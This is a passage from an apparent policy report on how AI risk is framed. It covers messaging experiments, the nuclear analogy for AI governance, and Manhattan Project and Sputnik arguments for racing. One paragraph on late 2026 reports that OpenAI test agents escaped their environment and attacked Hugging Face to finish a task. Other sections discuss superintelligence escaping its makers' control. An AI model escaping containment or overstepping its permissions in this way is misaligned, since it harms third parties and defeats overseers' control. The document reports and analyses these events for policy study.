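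- The "stay ahead" message called for more American investment and quoted a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The "war risk" message warned that the race could end in catastrophe and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The "common humanity" message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also said that people could create AI for the good of the world.

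Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantages. The table shows the share who agreed somewhat or strongly, added up from the full results in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Invest in military AI | Cooperate with China |
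|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Agreement fell by only 3.3 percentage points, so the 27% is easy to misread. It is closest to the proportional fall in the average rating. Among those who gave an opinion, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.43 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). That is a fall of about 31%, so the published figure may come from a slightly different calculation.

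The 27% figure means very little because it depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.62 to 3.43, or 5%. The change itself is 0.19 on a scale that spans four points. GovAI's *Executive summary* calls it a slight decrease, which is a much better description.

The other two messages had no detectable effect on support for either policy. Support for military investment was, if anything, slightly lower after the message that mentioned the Manhattan Project. That comparison could still help people who want to race. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points in the share who agree, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as those in the better crime experiments. Opinion may also have changed since 2018. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think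 about the global AI race* (2026), 43% call American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

The experiment also can't show how the "AI arms race" metaphor affects opinion, because every participant read those words, including those who received no message. The Manhattan Project appeared in a paragraph that also claimed China was on course to win. If support had risen, the experiment couldn't have shown whether the historical comparison or the claim about China was responsible.

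An arms race implies that a country must choose between competing and cooperating, but participants mostly did not carry that inference over to AI. Their ratings of the two policies were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. Only people who had read the war risk message showed more sign of treating the policies as alternatives, and their correlation was still only −0.12. A speaker who wants an audience to see a conflict between racing and cooperating will probably have to explain it.

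### "Pandora's box" and "social progress"

In March 2020, University of Delaware researchers tested two opposite descriptions of AI on 1,936 Americans (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*). They called the descriptions "Pandora's box" and "social progress". These names are misleading for anyone looking for evidence on metaphors, because the descriptions were a plain warning and a plain promise, and neither mentioned Pandora or her box. The warning said that, according to some people, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The promise mentioned safety, better lives and solutions to the world's problems.

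The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by asking about its development, public funding for research and a complete ban. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the promise and 2.41 among those who read only the warning, a small but statistically significant difference. It averaged 2.50 among people who read neither message and 2.55 among those who read both. Neither of these averages differed detectably from the average for either message alone.

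The group that saw no message may not have been neutral. Everyone first read a definition of AI, borrowed from a Monmouth poll, that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Rethink Priorities suspects that this phrase made people in a later Monmouth poll more pessimistic, because it brings to mind a hostile machine. If so, everyone had already read part of the warning in the definition, and the messages had less effect than they might have otherwise.

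Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, which come closer to a comparison than the text does. One set showed Skynet and a robot from the *Terminator* films, along with Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Another showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and a third showed two friendly robots. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did when combined with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the promise and saw the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains.

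That gap of about half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of roughly 120 people each. Picking the extremes afterwards exaggerates the difference, and the combined effect of text and pictures was small overall. The finding still gives some support to the idea that a source has more influence when the speaker makes its meaning clear. A picture of the Terminator alone, for example, could be a warning or a joke.

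### Metaphors for bias in AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that tests wording for nonprofits, has come closest to a randomized test of metaphors for AI, though the metaphors were about bias rather than catastrophe. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online surveys with 7,867 American adults in total, which FrameWorks says it ran between July 2022 and March 2023.

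In one survey, some participants read that AI results "echo" the biases of society, and others read that AI "amplifies" them. Another group read about companies mining data. A separate survey tested a message that AI tears data into shreds and tapes them back together. Each message was a short paragraph, and a control group read nothing before answering the questions.

The "echo" message alone made little difference. When it included the claim that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group. The "amplify" message raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 4% and reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about the same amount.

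These changes cannot all be credited to the metaphors, because each paragraph also stated literally that society is biased, that the bias ends up in AI results and that people are harmed. Reading that is likely to change how people answer questions about bias in AI, even without a metaphor. Like the first crime experiments, the study did not test a literal version of the same text, and the omission matters more here because the control group read nothing. The largest change in FrameWorks' published charts, 7.2%, came from a message that used the old programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and also explained the problem in plain words.

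Some of the results may also be due to chance. The third survey tested 14 messages on at least five kinds of question. In 70 comparisons, about three or four would be expected to be statistically significant at the usual threshold even if none of the messages worked. The results FrameWorks published for its metaphors are also about people's understanding of bias. The surveys asked about policies such as compulsory audits of training data, but the published results show no change in support for any of them.

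FrameWorks' advice could also make things harder for people who warn about misalignment. FrameWorks treats the belief that AI doesn't need humans as a misconception, and recommends telling people how much human work goes into every stage of an AI system. Two messages that did so reduced that belief by 4% and 6%. This makes sense for bias, because it directs attention to the people who chose the data. But people also gave Rethink Priorities "AI will always rely on humans" as a reason why AI could not be a threat. Campaigners against biased hiring software and campaigners against loss of control may each be strengthening a belief that the other group is trying to weaken.

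### What a side-by-side trial would need

Some researchers think comparisons have more influence when the subject is unfamiliar. If so, the experiments from 2018 and 2020 were well timed to find large effects, because few people had used a modern chatbot and most had no settled opinion about AI. The effects they found were small. A concrete comparison with a bomb or a cigarette company might have a larger effect than a general warning, but the existing experiments give no particular reason to expect it.

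A pilot with about 40 people could not settle the question. With 20 people reading each of two wordings, chance alone could produce a gap of about 30 percentage points, so the pilot could not reliably detect a real effect of 7 points, which is typical of research on other subjects. To have a good chance of detecting 7 points on an evenly divided question, researchers would need roughly 800 people for each wording, or nearly 5,000 to test five comparisons against a plain version. Measuring differences among the five comparisons would take more people, because those differences are likely to be smaller.

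Small studies are better suited to finding out how people understand a comparison. FrameWorks interviewed 50 people individually about seven candidate metaphors, including steroids, a telescope and a rigged game, to explore what each led them to think about AI. Such interviews can reveal unintended inferences, but not how common those inferences would be among the wider public.

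## Comparing AI to nuclear weapons to argue for control

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually arguing for government control. They say that AI, like the bomb, could kill on a vast scale, and that governments should control it much as they control nuclear technology, by licensing plants, inspecting other countries' facilities and signing treaties on who may have the weapons. Several heads of AI companies make this comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how to regulate AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who warned about the bomb before it existed. Both examples come from Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of an article that the American magazine published in September 2026. *Nuclear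 Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave the IAEA as an example, after an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

The scale of a danger is a reason to want control, but it does not show that control is possible. Nuclear control works as well as it does because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Critics of the comparison mostly cite four differences. Anyone who has a trained AI model can copy it. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI has civilian uses in nearly every industry. And no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments that the danger from AI is real. Each difference seriously weakens the case for some nuclear-inspired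 policies but has very little effect on the case for others.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries do not use it as cover for weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the checks work. Inspectors visit nuclear sites and report to the agency's board. The agency can't punish countries itself, but if the board believes that a country is breaking its commitments, it can take the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or turn to military action.

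In mid-2023 some academics, companies and governments, along with the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which develops the idea. The reasoning is that rivals who distrust each other will still accept limits if a neutral body checks that everyone complies.

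Copying is the biggest problem for this policy. Nuclear inspectors depend on records of what a plant received, what it used and what is left, so a missing kilogram of plutonium shows up as a gap. Copying an AI model leaves no gap, because the original is still there. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests logs of who has accessed an AI system and how they used it, as the counterpart of these nuclear records. Such logs would help inside a company that wants to follow the rules, but they would not record the use of a stolen copy on other computers.

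Some critics also say that the IAEA has failed in its own field. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations. The record is more mixed. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that the discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences, and that a country with a Security Council veto can protect itself and its allies from punishment. The agency is good at checking declared sites but much weaker at finding hidden ones. An AI agency would probably have the same weakness, and a data centre's purpose is easier to hide than a plutonium plant.

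The International Atomic Energy Agency gained more power after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A 1997 protocol gives its inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it. This supports the proposal's view that an AI agency could start with modest powers and add to them.

The leading role of private firms in AI is less of an obstacle to international control than it first seems. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies run many nuclear power plants under national licences, and the IAEA deals with their governments. An AI agency could also work through governments, provided that each one first had a regulator able to inspect its own companies.

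### Limits on who may build

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides countries into those that had tested a bomb by 1967 and all others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), following an analysis by Klein and Patrick, describes the treaty as a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept IAEA checks.

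The *Foreign Affairs* article describes an AI version by Haydn Belfield, a Google DeepMind researcher, in which only countries with strong enough domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips. Another proposal, which Hatz calls an adaptation of the NPT, would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits with the rest. Both assume that having fewer builders reduces the danger, and that countries will accept an unequal arrangement if they get something in return.

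A country would lose more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. Countries that gave up the bomb hoped never to use it anyway, and they could still build reactors. A country that agreed not to build advanced AI would depend on foreign suppliers for a technology that its banks, hospitals and army all want. Critics of the nuclear comparison most often object that AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a nuclear framework raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology and AI is not. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such systems and proposes an "AI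 cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Supporters can answer part of this. They want to limit only the few most capable systems, and a treaty on those would not affect the software that schedules hospital appointments. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, which the NPT can accommodate partly because they are physically different from military ones. Uranium in fuel for a typical reactor contains 3 to 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%, so an inspector can measure which one a plant is making. But an AI model that finds security flaws for a network's defenders can find the same flaws for an attacker. According to Hatz, Hickey's work on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles concludes that AI treaties will need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Until someone develops these, sharing the benefits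 of the most capable models will often spread their dangers too.

The comparison also tends to overstate what the treaty achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. But the *Foreign Affairs* article argues that pressure from the superpowers often did more than international institutions, and that some countries found the weapons too expensive. South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing the bomb after the United States combined threats with security guarantees. Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because of the cost, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to build it anyway. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, did not join until 1992.

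On this account, the NPT worked best where a powerful country was willing to enforce it and the other country could do without nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for AI would therefore need the United States and China to agree first, and then to pressure countries with far stronger commercial reasons to refuse.

An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would also do little about misalignment. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which is tolerable only because the weapons do nothing until a person orders a launch. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay, contrasts this with AI that could act without orders, and calls for a ban that applies to everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for such a ban, since it prohibits chemical weapons for all its members. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)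 names both treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

### Chips in the place of uranium

Because software is so hard to track, many proposals would control hardware instead. Training the most capable systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments could register the chips, license and inspect large data centres, and block chip sales to anyone who won't cooperate. Hatz describes a 2024 analysis in which Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier for governments to control than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

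Of the three parallels, this one fits the nuclear case best because AI and nuclear weapons both depend on a scarce input that few suppliers can make. Whoever controls the supply of that input can limit the dangerous product.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. And once developers have trained a model, its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) can spread without the chips that trained it. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen weights can be copied a thousand times in an afternoon. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. Any fixed limit on chips would therefore weaken over time.

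A narrower policy is still defensible despite these differences. Chip controls can slow a country or company that hasn't yet trained a dangerous system, but they have to be combined with strict security for the model weights. They can do very little about a model that anyone can already download. Hatz also cites a 2023 study by Baker, who examined how countries verify nuclear arms control and concluded that AI treaties could be about as manageable to verify if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

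*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that individual countries, not the IAEA, run nuclear export controls, and that they coordinate through a separate body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An international AI agency would likewise depend on the governments of the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines to act.

### The Baruch Plan and the missing Hiroshima

The first serious attempt to control nuclear weapons failed, although many people remember Hiroshima as having frightened the world into agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June as an American offer. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and the United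 States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe point to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

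The history of nuclear control weakens the objection that AI has had no Hiroshima. Hatz reports that several critics contrast the present disagreement about AI with a united response to the bombing. But sixteen months after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on control, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later. A disaster can make governments take radical proposals seriously, as Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it did in the 1940s, without making them accept any. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from 1945 that a terrible AI accident would produce a treaty, or that a treaty is impossible without one.

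Opponents of an AI treaty also use arms-control history. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and is behind in important areas. It cites Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War. The Baruch Plan seems to be a counterexample, since the Soviet Union was behind and refused the deal. Much of the difference is due to the terms. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up while the United States kept its bombs for the time being, whereas a limit on the most advanced AI would mainly hold back the leader.

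The warning about cheating is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on trust, but a weaker reason to reject one with inspections, which exist because governments expect cheating. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. But missiles are much easier to count than training runs, so NIPP's objection is stronger for AI than for missiles.

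### Hatz's reply to the critics

In a review of 43 works, Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. The works fall into four groups, covering the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, treaties and institutions, and domestic regulation of nuclear safety. Hatz argues that critics treat the comparison as a template to copy, but that researchers also use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike.

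Researchers use the comparison with nuclear weapons to borrow concepts, such as deterrence, that help them describe how AI differs. For example, most researchers in the review agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is not a weapon. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear rivalry with one of companies racing for a patent, and found that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers also draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project, and concluded that AI developers can't leave safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals will be close behind them. Nuclear history also makes bold options easier to discuss. Officials in 1946 seriously considered giving the most dangerous nuclear activities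 to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent.

This is a good answer to people who think a list of differences settles the matter, but it doesn't show that the comparison has been good for policy. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, so the collection will contain many authors who found the comparison useful. The review also did not measure whether any government made a better decision because of the comparison. And as Zaidi and Dafoe admit, all these lessons come from a single history, which could easily have gone differently.

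Researchers are also the main people who use the comparison in these three ways, and they have the space to explain its limits. A politician who says in a speech that AI is like the bomb usually leaves out the qualifications. Hatz's defence is therefore much stronger for research papers than for campaign slogans.

### A single explosion, a button and a state owner

Listeners may picture a single explosion even if the speaker never mentioned one. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear launch is misleadingly simple. It suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far away, because AI could also disrupt global systems in uncertain ways that build on each other. Someone who expects a single explosion may see no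 harm in waiting, since nothing has exploded yet. But AI could also cause sudden harm, for instance through an attack on a power grid, so the nuclear winter comparison would mislead some listeners into expecting only gradual harm.

The comparison also borrows the image of the nuclear button. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) quotes a former colleague of Altman's who did not think he should have "his finger on the button". The article calls the image partly useful, because one executive can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. It adds that voters choose the American president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, while executives answer to investors. But the image is misleading about how the harm happens, because a missile causes destruction within an hour of launch, whereas the harm from a released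 model depends on what many users do with it or on what the system does without anyone's order.

The comparison may also lead listeners to imagine that a state owns and guards AI, and to conclude that somebody is already in charge of it. The American military keeps its nuclear weapons in its own custody, but AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

These are plausible guesses, but the evidence for them is weak. CISAC argues about the analogy without reporting a survey of what people imagine, and the remark about Altman comes from an insider. Comments that Rethink Priorities collected in 2023 show that some people thought nuclear war was far worse than AI, but they don't show that those people pictured a blast, a button or a government owner. War on the Rocks mentions polls in which most Americans were uncomfortable with one president having sole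 authority to launch. They may feel the same about one executive controlling one model, but polls about missiles can't establish that.

### The comparison in late 2026

By June 2026 the United States was applying export controls, a familiar tool of nuclear policy, to AI models as well as chips. According to the Persuasion essay, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks. When the company released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. It could do so because it ran the models on computers it controlled. The same order would have had little effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

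In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. War on the Rocks cites the attack as evidence that AI will be harder to secure than warheads. The *Foreign Affairs* article says that this and similar incidents alarmed Washington but are unlikely to sustain political pressure by themselves, because they were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage.

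Support for the comparison extends beyond AI executives and beyond one political party. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a column on a conservative American site, Maness urges readers to apply nuclear lessons to AI. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), however, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

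In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast from the same month, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Hatz's fourth group of works supports this, since it concerns the licensing of nuclear plants, which a regulator can do without a rival power's agreement. Some of these works propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators must. This would avoid much of the trouble with the treaty proposals, because governments routinely license private businesses and can limit a licensing requirement to the most capable systems. The main difficulty is proving that the risks are below the threshold. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's cooling will fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has an equally established way to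 calculate how often an AI system will act against its developer.

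## Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project and Sputnik to argue for racing

People who want the United States to build advanced AI as fast as possible cite much of the same nuclear history as people who want an agency for AI like the one for atomic energy, but start with earlier events. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and six years later the Manhattan Project, a secret American wartime programme, had built one first. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the United States responded by spending heavily on science, schools and missiles. Advocates of racing conclude that a democracy competing with a dictatorship should spend whatever it takes, finish first and avoid rules that would slow it down.

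The argument for racing to build AI holds only if a rival is close, the first to finish gains a decisive lead, and the winner can control what it builds. Nuclear history gives little support to any of these claims. Germany was far from building a bomb, and four years as the only nuclear power did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The bomb could not pursue aims of its own, so its history is little evidence that the winner could control AI. There is still a serious case for keeping a lead over China, but mainly because a lead would allow time to slow down.

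### From an essay series to an executive order

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 everyone in Washington would be asking, "do we need an AGI Manhattan Project?" and that the answer would be yes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

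Aschenbrenner's version is less military than the name implies. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and he expects AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of the new one. He calls his main claim a prediction, but he also calls the project the "only sane" option. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about investment and military importance but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

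Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the idea official advice. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission's two specific proposals were that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. These measures would give private companies money and priority, which is much more modest than the Manhattan Project, a government project run by General Leslie Groves with its own secret towns and factories.

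The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes that the report also described the United States and China as "neck and neck". The report's phrase refers to critical and emerging technologies in general, with each country ahead in some of them, but someone who reads it next to the top recommendation could easily mistake it for a finding that China is about to reach AGI.

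In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment". He did not say what should follow from this. It was reasonable to conclude that the American lead was shorter than many people had assumed, but wrong to conclude, as the comparison suggests, that America had fallen behind. The Soviet Union launched a satellite before anyone else, whereas DeepSeek roughly matched a type of model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The surprise was how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, while the Soviet Union kept its rocket technology secret.

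That November, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order describes a race for dominance in AI, but it directs the Department of Energy to combine federal data and computers into a platform for scientific research. It does not direct anyone to build AGI, so advocates of a crash programme for superintelligence can't fairly cite it as an example of one.

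Race language was still common in 2026. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping America's lead. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used a different precedent in a joint report on Chinese AI models that November. Its foreword compares the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

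The Huawei comparison leads to different policies because the danger is dependence on a supplier, and a country can become dependent without losing any race. The committee recommends building an American alternative to China's freely downloadable models and finding out where the Chinese models are in use. Huawei is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project for software that American companies are already running.

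### Whether a rival is close

Fear of a German bomb was sensible in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But the German army gave up on building one in 1942 because it did not expect results in time for the war. German physicists never even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, American investigators found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made, but the Manhattan Project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

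Aschenbrenner emphasises an earlier part of this history, when officials were slow to listen to Leo Szilard, and his colleague Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. This is a fair warning against ignoring a danger until it is obvious, but it doesn't show that Germany was close to a bomb. The end of the story suggests that a government should decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

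The alarm after Sputnik was also partly mistaken. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, analysts used satellite photographs to help reduce their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant that the United States was ahead. Some of the money still did good, because Congress had created NASA and paid for science education, but the false gap also encouraged an American missile build-up that the Soviet Union then tried to match. Hatz's review includes work by Barnhart, who emphasises how much national prestige drove the space race, but prestige is a poor basis for deciding which AI systems a country needs.

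China in 2026 is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that China's models were, at best, equal to those of second-tier American developers, and the House committee now describes them as near the frontier. But the committee also finds that much of their apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The U.S.-China commission still sees a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

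If China stays close behind by copying American research, speeding up that research also speeds up China's. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the Soviet precedent makes it worth taking seriously. Spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union so much detail that its first bomb was nearly a copy of an American one. Aschenbrenner rightly concludes that companies should secure their research before the government spends heavily to speed it up.

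A capable rival may also be pursuing a goal other than being first to superintelligence. The House committee describes China's free distribution of models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on them. Building superintelligence sooner would do little to stop that strategy.

### What the first to finish would gain

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who argue for racing usually make a milder claim. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has written about "robust military superiority".

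In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could fit decades of military research into a few years, so a superintelligence lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, might be just as decisive. It might even let the leading side find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines.

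The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for racing to build AI, because the United States got the bomb first and couldn't easily turn that advantage into control. From 1945 to 1949 it had the only nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union still imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The Americans had only a few dozen bombs by 1948, and using them would have meant another world war.

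Defenders of racing can reply that a superintelligence could design its successor, whereas a bomb can't design a better bomb. This difference is real and favours their side, but it also means that the case for a decisive lead rests on a forecast about AI, to which the Manhattan Project adds only a sense of scale. The forecast has to cover factories and armies as well as software. In the Gulf War, the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and trained people to use, and a laboratory with a better model would not yet have such weapons or people trained to use them.

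Others doubt that there will be a single finishing line. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to keep a decisive lead for long. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies also wants the United States to win, but by getting more of the world to adopt American AI. How much a delay matters therefore depends on what the winner gets and when. If American Global Strategies is right about what winning means, a three-month delay for safety testing would do little harm to America's chances, and customers abroad might prefer the tested product.

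### Whether the winner controls what it builds

Finishing the Manhattan Project first meant possessing the bomb, but a government that builds superintelligence first may not control it, because the system could be misaligned. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article that wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race, accepts that existential risks "remain for any winner". That concession makes the comparison to the bomb a much weaker argument for racing.

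*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published soon after the commission's recommendation, argues that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country power over all others, that country's rivals have a strong reason to attack before the system is built. A system that can defeat armies can probably also escape its makers' control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to prevent that. The few people in charge of such a system could also ignore courts and elections.

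They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too, so inspections could be enough to stop the race.

The chance *p* that the winner loses control determines which of these two games the countries are in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning with a system it controls at 100, restraint on both sides at 60, and losing control at −300. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100 − 400*p*, which beats restraint only when *p* is below 10%. A government that puts the risk at 2% will race even if it trusts its rival to hold back, while one that puts it at 20% will want an agreement. Katzke and Futerman's argument should therefore persuade only leaders who already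 take loss of control seriously.

Rivals with that concern can also help each other avoid accidents while they compete. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex technologies were harder to share because explaining them exposed sensitive information, which required more trust. AI safety methods may also be hard to share when explaining them would reveal how a company trains its models.

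### The best case for racing

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety, and argues that the United States therefore needs a large lead. He says nobody would dare to pause with a lead of two months, but a leader two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research, and still be ahead. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous.

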